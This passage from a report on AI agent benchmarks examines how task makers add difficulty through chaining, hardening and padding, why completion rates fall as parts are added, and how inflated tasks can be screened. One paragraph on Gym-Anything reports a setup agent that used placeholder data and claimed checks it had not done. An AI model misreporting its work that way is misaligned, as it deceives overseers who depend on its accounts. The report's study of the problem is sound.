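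Benchmark makers can also expand an existing task by asking for more answers. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) has 100 web search tasks, 95 of which came from other benchmarks such as Mind2Web 2. It requires the agent to give a supporting web address for each item in its answer, and it adds a minimum number of items where the original request didn't say how many the user wanted.

The web addresses help the user as well as the grader, which checks each item only against the pages that the agent cites. The minimum is harder to justify from the user's side, because it enters directly into the score. If the task requires $N$ items and the agent finds $C$ correct ones, its score is

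$$\frac{\min(C, N)}{N}.$$

Suppose someone needs a conference venue and would be happy with one good option. If the adapted task requires five, an agent that returns one perfect venue scores 20%. But graders need some number to tell a thorough answer from a cursory one. Liu and colleagues also state both requirements in the prompt, so no agent fails because of a hidden one.

### Long tasks from easy subtasks

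Odysseys at least begins with something a person did. *AGENTSYNTH* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a project from the University of California, Berkeley, generated more than 6,000 desktop tasks automatically, without real users. A full six-part sequence costs about $0.60.

The pipeline starts with a persona, a short description of a fictional person. A language model is given the persona and a screenshot of the desktop, and proposes a task this person might do in at most five basic actions. An agent attempts it, and another model checks the screenshots. If the agent only partly succeeded, a different model rewrites the task to describe what the agent accomplished. The pipeline then proposes an easy follow-up that depends on the earlier work, and the cycle repeats. Finally, a summarising model combines the subtasks into one request.

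The number of subtasks determines the difficulty level, so a task can be hard even if none of its subtasks is. Level 1 is the first subtask alone, and level 6 is a summary of all six. From level 1 to level 6, the average number of actions rises from 5 to 45, and the average number of programs from 1.2 to 3.3.

Chaining solves a problem for benchmark makers, who need proof that their tasks are possible. When the team asked a model to write long tasks in one go, their agent completed only 11% of the hardest ones, leaving the rest without a working solution. With chaining, the figure was 52% even at level 6. The team calls the principle information asymmetry, because the pipeline only has to take the next easy step, while the agent under test has to work out the whole sequence from a summary.

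A chain of steps can be useless to the user even when each step follows from the last. One published example uses the persona of a senior at Kentucky Wesleyan College. The agent searches for the college's 2024 academic calendar, finds the graduation date and opens the calendar application. It then scrolls back month by month from March 2025 to June 2024, creates an event called "Graduation Day" with a note about bringing a gown, and sets a reminder for the day before.

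A student might well want such a reminder, but this one is for a graduation that took place on May 3, 2024, and the calendar apparently opened ten months later, in March 2025. The reminder did build on the earlier steps, which is what the pipeline checked for in each follow-up.

The example also shows that more subtasks don't always make a task more artificial. The level 4 version ends after the scrolling, so the agent must page back through the calendar to prepare for an event it never has to add. In the level 5 version, the agent skips the scrolling and adds the event, which makes the task longer but more sensible.

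In another example, a teenager wants to confront a parent about investments in fossil fuels. Finding an article, noting a statistic and listing three greener investments would help with that conversation. The agent must then enter "Fossil Fuels" with the value 200 and "Renewables" with the value 20 into a spreadsheet, and start to create a pivot table. The task doesn't specify what the numbers measure, and a pivot table, which summarises large amounts of data, is unnecessary for two numbers. The requirement to start the table without finishing it may come from the rewriting step, which turns an incomplete attempt into a description of what the agent did.

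Human annotators rated 91% of a sample of 100 tasks as feasible and realistic. But they were judging whether a real user could "plausibly complete this task using standard software tools". A person could complete the pivot table task, for example. The rating is therefore good evidence that the tasks are possible, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone would ask for them.

In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the parts of a task belong together. Their program maps the pages of a website, selects two related pages and has a model write a question that can't be answered without both. A filter rejects questions that merely join two lookups with "and". This targets the main weakness of chaining, but a question can depend on two pages and still lack a purpose. One of the published questions asks for the combined price of two pairs of football cleats and which pair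 has the higher customer rating. Few shoppers would need both answers, since the total is useful for buying both pairs and the ratings are useful for choosing between them.

Three raters scored 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks for complexity and realism, on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated the GTA tasks the most complex (2.35) and the least realistic (1.53). Tasks from AgentTrek, which are derived from online tutorials, were rated the least complex (1.23) and the most realistic (1.98). The study is small, and the raters agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that generating questions from links between pages may produce ones that people wouldn't naturally ask.

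### Adding obstacles around the task

A task's author can also make it harder without adding to the request, by changing the files, records and people the agent has to deal with.

In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) use the term "hardening" for making a simple task more difficult. They work at Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. The agents they test send commands directly to simulated applications instead of clicking through a desktop. They started with the general patterns of workflows that customers had submitted with negative feedback, favouring those that were difficult to set up, and used language models to turn these patterns into tasks. When a task was too easy, the team added irrelevant data, included incorrect records with names similar to the correct ones, required extra lookups to find key facts, made it unclear which application held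 those facts, or introduced business policies that override one another.

In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must consult a priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important event as rescheduled and post a summary for colleagues. The solution notes also include checking the inbox for emails that override the policy. This obstacle could easily arise in a real job, since offices do change their rules by email and an assistant who missed the change would move the wrong meeting.

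The same holds for most of the other techniques, since every customer database has similar names and irrelevant records. But Shepard and Salimans developed the techniques by testing what current models struggle with, and applied more of them to the private tasks that determine the official scores. This shows that the obstacles make tasks harder for models, but not that a real company's data contains so many of them at once.

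The team checked that the tasks were solvable by writing hints that name the commands to use but leave out the values. With these hints, even small models scored roughly 80% to 100%. The team also wrote some simple workflows without the noise. Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 97% on these, while the best models score below 10% on the benchmark itself. The simple workflows are different tasks with more explicit instructions, so the entire gap can't be attributed to hardening. The two authors could inspect only a sample of the tasks by hand, and they acknowledge that some may be unrealistic or impossible.

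*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks for personal assistants, includes difficulty in its criteria for accepting a task. A person supplies a short hint, such as a tracker for AI conferences. A language model generates several challenging scenarios, selects one that is complex enough, and writes the task, its files and a grading program. Another model then scores the task out of 100, partly by checking whether it contains recognised types of difficulty. Tasks that score too low go back for repair, and the accepted ones needed 2.67 rounds on average.

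The first two columns below summarise the types of difficulty that Liang and colleagues list. The third applies the test from the previous section by giving a case where the obstacle would be part of the user's job.

| Type | Examples | When it belongs to the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data inconsistency | Sources that disagree, dates in different formats | The user's records really come from several places |
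| Dependency reasoning | Hidden prerequisites, steps that must happen in order | The real process has the same prerequisites |
| Noise filtering | Drafts, test records, dead links | The user's own files are cluttered |
| Entity format | Aliases, abbreviations, email addresses to match to people | People in the records go by several names |
| Output precision | Fixed field names, strict sorting, exact error messages | Another program will read the output |

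Any of these types of difficulty can be genuine, but the list doesn't show whether they are in a particular task. A checker that looks for conflicting sources will find any that were put in the task, even if a person's real conference notes wouldn't contain them. If a task fails for being too easy, the simplest fix is to add another obstacle. Output precision is the most doubtful type because it closely resembles what Bercovich called clerical difficulty. Liang and colleagues had human annotators check every accepted task for realism, which provides some protection against artificial difficulty.

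Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, went further and wrote the solution before the request. They extended an existing benchmark in which the agent works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company and talks to a simulated customer. A solution is a sequence of tool calls, such as looking up a reservation, searching for flights and changing the booking. TASTE samples a sequence, and a language model then invents a customer whose problem requires it.

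Most random sequences make no sense. In the airline setting, only 6.7% of them passed as plausible. The team therefore trained a simple statistical model on a language model's verdicts about which sequences could arise in a realistic situation. Let $c$ stand for the two most recent tools in a sequence. Leaving aside an exponent that changes during training, the probability that tool $t$ comes next is proportional to

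$$\frac{S^{+}(t \mid c)}{S^{-}(t \mid c)^{\lambda}},$$

where $S^{+}$ measures how often $t$ follows $c$ in plausible sequences, $S^{-}$ measures the same for implausible ones, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily the implausible examples count. For instance, changing a reservation straight after cancelling it occurs mainly in implausible sequences. This makes the denominator large and the ratio small, so the sampler tends to avoid that step. The share of plausible sequences rose to 86.7%. The team then grouped similar sequences and took a typical one from each group, to cover many different patterns of tool use.

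The sampling is mainly for variety, but it can also favour difficulty, because agents do worse on longer sequences and on those that change more records. Most of the deliberate difficulty comes later, in a stage Keren and colleagues call evolution. A language model makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative, so they might give wrong information or demand something the policy forbids. It also adds decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The correct sequence of tool calls stays the same, but success rates fall by about a third to a half.

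These obstacles are easier to defend than the customer's goal, because flights sell out and customers make mistakes, whereas the model invented the goal to explain a sequence that already existed. In Odysseys, somebody once wanted each part of a chained task, even if nobody wanted the whole. In TASTE, the main evidence that anyone would need the service is that a language model rated the sequence as plausible.

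### Starting from the work itself

XLANG Lab took the opposite approach in *OSWorld 2.0* and looked for long pieces of work that already existed. Trained annotators wrote most of the 108 tasks. Each annotator first learned about a field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software, then looked for workflows in Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own daily work. They then wrote a draft that specified the instruction, the input files and the expected result. A second annotator checked whether the draft was feasible, clearly gradable and different from existing tasks.

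The lab requires difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another, not from repetition or from joining separate subtasks. Under this rule, a reviewer would reject the kitchen task and would probably also send back the ten-shop bagel ranking, since most of its extra work is repeating the same lookup.

Faults similar to all three that the lab found in model-written proposals appear in the methods above. The teenager's unexplained values of 200 and 20 are a small example of unrealistic input files, and a recipe followed by a dishwasher video is a shallow workflow of unrelated operations. A rubric that requires open tabs can reject a valid solution if an agent finds the right answer and then closes the page. The lab's complaints come from one team's experience, not a measured error rate, but the examples that other teams chose to publish suggest that the faults are common.

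The main example in *OSWorld 2.0* is an expense claim. The agent must follow a PDF guide through an outdated reimbursement website, work out the correct amount from messy receipts, and trace the order through the user's email and bank account. It must also find missing employee details in an earlier report, ask the user about an inconsistency, and respond to a new email that changes the claim partway through.

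This task has as many obstacles as a hardened one, and the lab put them there deliberately. It labels its tasks with ten kinds of challenge, such as conflicting records and hidden information, and sends the agent new messages partway through. But here the obstacles affect whether the user gets their money. A missing bagel memo costs the user nothing, but the employer may refuse this claim if the agent enters the wrong amount or leaves out the employee details.

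Before accepting a task, the lab had two more annotators complete it, then ran several leading agents on it to find gaps in the grading. This is strong evidence that the tasks are solvable, but the evidence that they represent professional work is weaker, because many of the annotators learned these professions from tutorials instead of practising them. A tutorial can show someone how to do a job, but not how often people need it done or which parts they would hand to an agent.

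## Why do scores fall as parts are added, even when no part is hard?

Most of the methods above give an agent more things to get right. That alone can sharply reduce the share of tasks it completes, even when it can do each one of those things nearly every time.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a task has $n$ parts and the agent succeeds at each with probability $p$. Suppose also that the parts are independent, meaning that success or failure on one doesn't change the odds on the others. The probability that the agent completes the whole task is then

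$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n.$$

The table shows the result for three levels of reliability. An Odysseys task has about six rubric items on average and at most twelve, while a task in *OSWorld 2.0* averages about 27.

| Chance of success on each part | 6 parts | 12 parts | 27 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 6% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% | 25% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 76% |

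The partial score doesn't change along a row. An agent that gets 95% of parts right has a partial score of 95% whether the task has six parts or 27, but its binary completion rate drops from 74% to 25% solely because the task has more parts.

The bagel order from the previous section shows how padding lowers scores in this way. An agent that gets each figure right 95% of the time will get all three totals right for three shops in 86% of attempts. If the grader requires all thirty figures behind the ten-shop ranking, the same agent passes 21% of the time.

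The calculation also explains why long tasks appeal to benchmark makers. Two agents that are right 95% and 99% of the time are hard to tell apart on single lookups, but they would score 25% and 76% on 27-part tasks.

### Why the calculation is usually too pessimistic

For Odysseys, Jang and colleagues published both the share of rubric items met and the share of tasks with perfect results, so we can check whether the parts of real benchmark tasks are independent. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of rubric items. If the items were independent, with six per task, it would get perfect results on $0.689^6$, or about 11%, of tasks. It achieved perfect results on 44.5%.

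The prediction fails because the misses were clustered in certain tasks. If an agent misses 30 of the 600 items in a set of 100 six-item tasks, its partial score is 95%. It completes 70% of the tasks if every miss falls in a different task, but 95% if the misses fill five whole tasks. In general, binary completion can range from $1 - n(1 - p)$, or zero if that is negative, up to $p$. For 27 parts at 95%, the range is 0% to 95%, so the 25% in the table depends heavily on assuming that misses are independent.

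Some of the clustering comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Opus got perfect results on 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. But misses also clustered within the hard tasks, where Opus met 53.2% of the items. If those misses were independent, with six items per task, Opus would have gotten perfect results on only about 2% of the hard tasks instead of 11.0%.

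An early mistake can also make later parts of the same attempt fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In an example the paper takes from another benchmark, an agent in a simulated company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is stored, then download it and start a server. The agent renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else and spends its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. It therefore also fails to download the code and start the server, though it might have managed both.

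As a result, the number of requirements is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. An extra requirement lowers scores little if the agent would miss it only when it had already missed others. For example, an agent that has just found nine prices on a website will probably find a tenth. A requirement lowers scores much more if it adds a new way to fail, such as having to use a site that blocks automated visitors.

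Clustering also means that Opus fell well short on most of the tasks it failed. The tasks it completed contribute 44.5 points to its average of 68.9. The other 55.5% of tasks contribute the remaining 24.4 points, so Opus met only about 44% of the items on those tasks.

Harsh grading explains little of Opus's shortfall on Odysseys, although grading errors could compound as an agent's mistakes do. On 120 of Opus's attempts, the grading model accepted 96% of the items that human annotators considered met. If its wrong rejections fell at random, it would fail about a fifth of flawless six-item attempts, but it failed only 3% of the attempts that people considered perfect. The model was also sometimes too lenient, as people disagreed with about 10% of the perfect scores it awarded.

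### One to six easy subtasks

AgentSynth offers a more direct test, because Xie and colleagues built its tasks by chaining together one to six easy subtasks. In the headline result, success fell from 18% at level 1 to 4% at level 6, which is a drop from nine successes to two, out of 50 tasks at each level. These figures are for one model, o4-mini, running without the planning and self-checking software that often surrounds an agent. A language model judged whether each attempt succeeded. It agreed with human judgement on 88% of a sample of attempts, and an error rate of that size could easily produce or hide a couple of successes.

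The results for a stronger agent, GPT-5.1 with the planning framework Agent S3, are more informative. This agent succeeds on 62% of single subtasks. The last column shows what it would score if every subtask had that same chance of success, independent of the others.

| Subtasks | Success rate | Prediction from independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
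| 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 6% |

With up to three subtasks, the agent did slightly worse than it would have if subtasks failed independently, and beyond three it did better. These differences are small given only 50 tasks per level, and the rise from 20% to 22% reflects a single task. Still, the pattern fits a mixture of compounding and clustering, since most of the loss came with the first two additions and an agent that could handle three subtasks could often handle six.

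People also lost points, completing 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks. They would get that score if they got each subtask right about 94% of the time. The agent's 14% should be compared with this 70% rather than with a perfect score, though it is still far lower.

A large number of actions alone doesn't cause such a steep fall. Xie and colleagues also had a model write whole tasks in one go, and kept those their own agent could complete. GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 passed 60% of the tasks meant to take 5 to 10 actions and 48% of those meant to take 20 to 30. This comparison favours the tasks written in one go, because an agent had already completed each from start to finish instead of one subtask at a time.

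### The longest workflows

The gap between the two scores is wider in *OSWorld 2.0*. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a partial score of 54.8% in June 2026. With 27 independent checkpoints per task, an agent with that score would complete about one task in eleven million. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, so its misses must have been very unevenly spread across them.

Two agents can also have nearly the same partial score but complete different numbers of tasks. When both could send several actions per turn, GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the partial credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and Opus completed 18.2%. That gap is five or six tasks out of 108, so some of it may be due to chance.

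Completion fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models XLANG Lab plotted completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

But length explains only part of the low overall score, since these agents failed about four in five of even the shortest tasks. Of the tasks that a person finishes within half an hour, XLANG Lab classed 11% as easy for agents and 44% as hard. One booking task, for example, requires the agent to close a pop-up that keeps moving. The long tasks are also different tasks from the short ones, and may involve different software or more specialised work, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

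### The rise in scores since June 2026

By late August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 63% on the benchmark, and Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had 73%. Both are partial scores, as is the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks, according to Steel, which maintains a leaderboard of published results. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) mistakenly took Sai's partial score to mean that it could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

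Among sites that track the benchmark, Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel ranks systems by partial score because partial scores distinguish them better.

The first row below is the June record. The rows for Sol, Muse Spark (a Meta model) and Opus 5 come from Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard, and those for Sai and Fable 5.1 are their makers' own figures. The last column gives the average share of requirements met on unfinished tasks, $(P - B)/(1 - B)$, where $B$ is binary completion and $P$ is the partial score.

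| System | Binary completion | Partial score | Share met on unfinished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

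These rows don't form a reliable ranking. Steel warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading, that OpenAI's August figures cover only a subset, and that Anthropic modified tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice with the same effort and tool settings, and the two scores differ by 13 percentage points, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring models in the table.

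Even so, the progress is probably real. The lower Opus 5 result is about 50% higher than the June record, and several companies' systems improved. The June scores clearly weren't a lasting limit on what agents could do.

Even the best result in the table leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished, so the rise in partial scores doesn't show that agents can do three-quarters of this work. Part of the rise comes from agents getting further on tasks they still fail. Sai has a higher partial score than the lower Opus 5 result but completed fewer tasks. A user who plans to finish the job themselves might prefer Sai, while someone who wants to hand it over completely would probably choose Opus.

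Fast progress also does not show whether the original difficulty was genuine, because scores can rise whether agents are getting better at useful tasks, such as filing expense claims, or at producing rankings that nobody needs.

### Running out of turns

With a step budget, extra parts can cause failure even when the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose the budget is 100 steps and each part takes 20. A flawless agent completes every five-part task and no six-part task. On the six-part tasks, its partial score may be 83%, but its binary completion rate is zero. If the evaluators double the budget, it completes those tasks too.

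Something similar happened on Odysseys, where Opus 4.6 ran out of turns on 39% of tasks under the original cap of 100. When Jang and colleagues raised the cap to 200, its rate of perfect results rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, which cut the share of imperfect results by more than half.

| Turns allowed | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect results, Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.5% |

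Its score was still rising at the 200-turn limit, which 14.5% of runs reached. If all of those runs had eventually succeeded, the score would have been 86%, so at least 14% of tasks failed for some reason other than a shortage of turns.

The effect was strongest on hard tasks. Jang and colleagues compared two models on 76 of them at the higher cap. Opus's score rose from about 10% under the original cap to 64.5%. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, completed one task by turn 100 and no others by turn 200, so its score stayed at 1.3%. Only about a tenth of its runs used all 200 turns. Under the original cap, both models failed at least nine in ten of these tasks, Opus mostly because it needed more turns and Qwen mostly because it lacked the ability.

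Opus could have done most of the work in the hard tasks with a longer limit, so the "hard" label and the 11% success rate make it look less capable than it is. The paper's main conclusion, that long web tasks remain unsolved, depends partly on the original cap.

A higher turn limit doesn't always help a capable model. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about 13% to 14% of tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 turns. It used only 95 on average, so the limit rarely stopped it.

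Whether a cap on turns creates artificial difficulty depends on whether it reflects a limit users would set. Users care about time and money rather than the number of turns. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best *OSWorld 2.0* run, and many users would stop it well before the 500th turn. A limit in minutes or dollars would reflect their concerns more directly. OpenAI takes a step toward this by reporting time alongside the score, with about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

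### Steps required and steps taken

An agent can run out of turns because the task needs many steps or because the agent wastes them. To tell these apart, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out a short sequence of actions for each of the 369 original OSWorld tasks. Two graduate students wrote the sequences and checked each other's work, and the team confirmed that each sequence earned a passing score. The team then compared the sequences with recorded attempts by 16 agents and found that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the tasks required.

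Abhyankar and colleagues also proposed a score that gives less credit for a wasteful success. Let $r_t$ be 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the task requires $e_t$ steps and the agent takes $a_t$, its average over $N$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t \frac{e_t}{a_t}.$$

An agent that completes a ten-step task in 20 steps gets half a point. The most efficient agent in the study, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, passed 41.4% of tasks but scored 28.2% on this measure. A stricter standard groups actions that need no new look at the screen, such as clicking on a box, typing and pressing Enter, into one step. The agent scored 17.4% under that standard. These agents date from 2025, and current ones may waste fewer steps.

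A fixed cap on turns is stricter for agents that waste more steps. Suppose a task requires 50 steps. An agent that takes 1.4 times as many as necessary finishes in 70 turns, while one that takes 2.7 times as many needs 135 and fails under a cap of 100. If a task author adds ten required steps, such as opening and arranging tabs, the first agent needs 14 more turns and the second needs 27 more.

Parts added late in a task can be especially slow, because many agents reread a growing record of the attempt at every step. Abhyankar and colleagues found that steps near the end can take three times as long as those at the beginning.

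For the same reason, the number of steps an agent takes is weak evidence of how long a task is. XLANG Lab points out that Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. But Opus 4.8, which also made one call at a time, averaged 191 on the same tasks and completed more of them. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

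The time a skilled person needs is a better measure of a task's length, because it doesn't depend on the agent being tested. But it doesn't show whether the task is padded, since a person also takes longer when a task requires ten menus instead of three.

### Ten to thirty parallel items

The lowest scores on Odysseys were zeros on the tour of all 30 baseball stadiums and other tasks with 10 to 30 venues. Jang and colleagues report that the agents often got stuck in the first stage, such as collecting game schedules, and never reached the flights, hotels or final document.

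Rubrics are supposed to give credit for partial progress, but these often bundle many results into one all-or-nothing requirement. One item for the stadium tour requires an official date and matchup for all 30 stadiums. An agent that finds 29 gets the same zero as an agent that finds none. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each stadium would meet the requirement only 21% of the time.

A longer limit helps with such tasks only if the agent divides its time sensibly. In a task to survey the academic job market, Opus spent about 175 of its 200 turns on the details of one graduate programme, at Indiana University, and ran out of turns before it could write the comparison of programmes the user had asked for.

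But an agent can still complete a task with many items. In another Odysseys task, someone who may need knee surgery asks for exactly ten qualified surgeons in New York City. The agent must enter five pieces of information about each surgeon in a spreadsheet, leave all ten profile pages open and summarise which hospitals appear most often. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 93 turns. It saved many turns by writing the whole table in code and pasting it into the spreadsheet at once.

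Jang and colleagues suggest that agents could handle such tasks better by delegating parts to other agents. For example, ten agents could each check one surgeon, and an eleventh could combine the results. If that solved the problem, the original failures would be due more to using one agent for everything than to an inability to read a surgeon's profile.

### When compounding is a fair thing to measure

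Testing unrelated parts together in one task reveals little that separate tests would not. If an agent gets each of six lookups right 95% of the time, it will get all six right about 74% of the time, and we can calculate that without combining them into one request. The combined task does test whether the agent remembers everything it was asked to do, but it is an indirect way to measure memory.

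One Odysseys user wants a weather report for a week of driving, with current conditions in Baltimore, the lowest temperature forecast for Syracuse, alerts in Ohio and expected snowfall on a map from Mount Holly. If the agent gets three of these right and says it couldn't find the fourth, the user still has most of what they wanted, so the partial score describes the outcome better than a zero.

Compounding is fairer when the parts depend on one another and the agent has to carry information between them. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent processes purchase requests while colleagues send new messages. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. The agent has to remember which purchases it has already approved and reconsider them. Separate tests that each start with the final rules would not require the agent to revise earlier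 decisions, which is what makes the task worth testing.

A high partial score also overstates how much the agent has helped when an incomplete result is useless. In another task, the agent must complete an application for a student visa document, but some of the required financial evidence is missing and the agent needs to ask the user for it. If the agent fills in everything else and submits the form anyway, it may earn many points, but the applicant could be refused.

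Some users also need to know how often they can accept a result without checking it. For them, the chance that every part is right matters more than the average share of correct parts, even if the parts are unrelated. An office manager who delegates forty invoices has to review all forty if one is likely to be wrong and nobody knows which.

This argument for binary completion holds only if the user needs every part. An agent that misses an unnecessary requirement, such as an open tab, can fail the whole task under binary completion, but would lose only about a sixth of the points under partial scoring on a typical Odysseys task.

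## How can an inflated task be recognised before any agent runs it?

An agent can finish the job and still fail the task because one unwanted tab is open, so benchmark makers have good reason to remove such requirements while the task is still a draft. At that stage, a reviewer has no failed attempts to study, only the request, its files, its rubric and perhaps the seed.

### The screen for hard Odysseys tasks

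Jang and colleagues used the most explicit screen for inflation on the 80 hard tasks that GPT-5.4 expanded from single browsing journeys. The screen starts with the writing instructions, which limit the broadening of a seed to one level and warn against added rankings, evidence tabs and memos. They also rule out "unrelated side quests" and allow a document or spreadsheet only if it would help the user. GPT-5.4 must reject any seed that can't become a hard task without obvious distortion, and give a reason.

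In a separate step, GPT-5.4 rejects candidates that are artificial, too short, too vague, out of date or badly matched to their rubric. A rejected candidate gets one more attempt if the seed still looks usable. Human reviewers then read the strongest candidates, remove those that seem inflated and edit awkward wording. Of the 2,380 seeds, 567 (24%) produced viable candidates and 80 (3%) reached the benchmark.

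The option to reject a seed is probably the screen's best feature, because a writer who must turn every lookup into a hard task has to pad some of the tasks. But the totals don't show how many candidates failed for being artificial. Some failed for being too short, and the easiest way to lengthen a task on the second attempt is to pad it.

Two of the rubric rules also work against the warning about evidence tabs. Each rubric must check "browser evidence" as well as the answer, and each rubric item must match something in the request. The simplest way to satisfy both rules is to have the user ask for open tabs.

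Another weakness is that GPT-5.4 judges tasks it wrote itself. If it tends to ask for decision memos when writing tasks, it will probably accept such requests as natural when judging them. Jang and colleagues compared their grading model with people and found a kappa of 0.79 on individual rubric items, but they give no agreement rate for judgements of artificiality. It is therefore unclear how often GPT-5.4 and a human reviewer would reject the same candidate task, or whether two human reviewers would agree.

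Even a fairly good judge lets through many inflated tasks if the writer produces enough of them. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of inflated candidates and accepts 90% of sound ones. If a fraction $q$ of all candidates are inflated, the inflated share of the accepted tasks is

$$\frac{0.2q}{0.2q + 0.9(1-q)}.$$

The share of accepted tasks that are inflated is 5% when a fifth of the candidates are inflated and 25% when three-fifths are. If every rejected candidate gets a second attempt and the rewrite leaves the padding in place, the 25% rises to 35%. The rates are invented, but they show why how well a screen works depends on the task writer as well as the judge.

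Some finished Odysseys tasks look inflated. In the task about knee surgeons, the agent must leave all ten surgeons' profiles open, even though the spreadsheet must already link to each one. The user also wants to know which hospitals dominate the specialty, but a tally of ten chosen surgeons can hardly show that. The paper doesn't say whether this task went through the screening, but it closely fits the writing instructions, with an exact count, measurable requirements and pages left open at the end.

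The tasks that GPT-5.4 chained from several journeys did not go through this screen, and some contain obvious side quests. In one, the user wants a green dress and matching shoes for an evening event, then asks whether a printing company accepts small orders of custom group shirts. The researchers checked that each chained prompt was coherent and traced each part to its source journey. The shirt question would pass the tracing check because somebody did look it up, but tracing doesn't show that it belongs in the same task as the dress.

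### Model judges of realism

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *JarvisGUI*, also used a language model to filter tasks, but compared its decisions with human ones. Their benchmark tests agents on workflows that can span Android, Windows and Ubuntu. A program builds each workflow by connecting small tasks whose inputs and outputs match. For example, a task that produces a spreadsheet can feed one that accepts any file.

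A workflow can be technically valid and still be useless, so Chen and colleagues used a model to rate each one from 1 to 5 on realism, coherence and whether a grader could assess it reliably. A coherent task has no "superfluous or meaningless steps", which is close to a definition of padding. They kept only tasks that scored 5 on all three.

They then inspected 50 composed tasks themselves and judged that 92% were fully correct and reflected real needs. They reported a kappa of about 0.92 between the filter's decisions and human judgement, far higher than the 0.3 that raters of the GTA tasks reached on complexity and realism.

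The figure is hard to interpret, however. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose the filter had accepted all 50 tasks and the human reviewers had accepted 46. They would agree on 92% of tasks, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 92% because the filter rejected nothing, so kappa would be zero. A kappa of 0.92 therefore requires some rejected tasks in the sample, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many. The reviewers had also written the benchmark and settled unclear cases by discussion, so the figure doesn't show how well independent reviewers would agree.

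A task can also get full marks for coherence even if its parts don't depend on one another. In 50 of the 150 composed tasks in the final benchmark, the agent does unrelated jobs on different devices. These tasks may be realistic, since people sometimes hand over several jobs at once, but a reviewer who wants to exclude them needs to ask a stricter question.

A judge should also be wary of the writer's explanations. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had one agent install and configure software for computer-use tasks and another audit the result. The first agent often used placeholder data or claimed to have checked things it hadn't. The researchers therefore told the auditor to ignore all comments in the code and rely on evidence such as screenshots.

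Their audit mostly checks whether the software and data are in order, but someone judging whether a task is inflated faces a similar problem with the motives written into Odysseys requests, such as wanting to compare pages "side by side".

Judging a task's difficulty from its text is also unreliable. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) audited 734 command-line tasks from six datasets in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* They found that the difficulty labels a language model assigned while generating tasks had little relation to how often models passed them.

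A task's work is the number of operations it requires, and its depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next command. Synthetic methods mostly added work rather than depth. Of the synthetic tasks that the test model solved, 94% could be passed within three turns.

Padding often adds steps that don't depend on each other. Reading ten menus instead of three is more work, but no menu affects how the agent reads the next. A reviewer can look for this on paper by marking which steps need an earlier result. This gives only a rough idea of the task's depth, because an agent may be able to write one script that covers every possible result, and only real attempts can show whether it does.

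### Warning signs for human reviewers

Bercovich lists warning signs drawn from reviewing Terminal-Bench tasks, and treats each as a reason to look closer at a task rather than to reject it. Some are visible in the draft, but others, such as several agents giving the same wrong answer, appear only after agents have tried the task.

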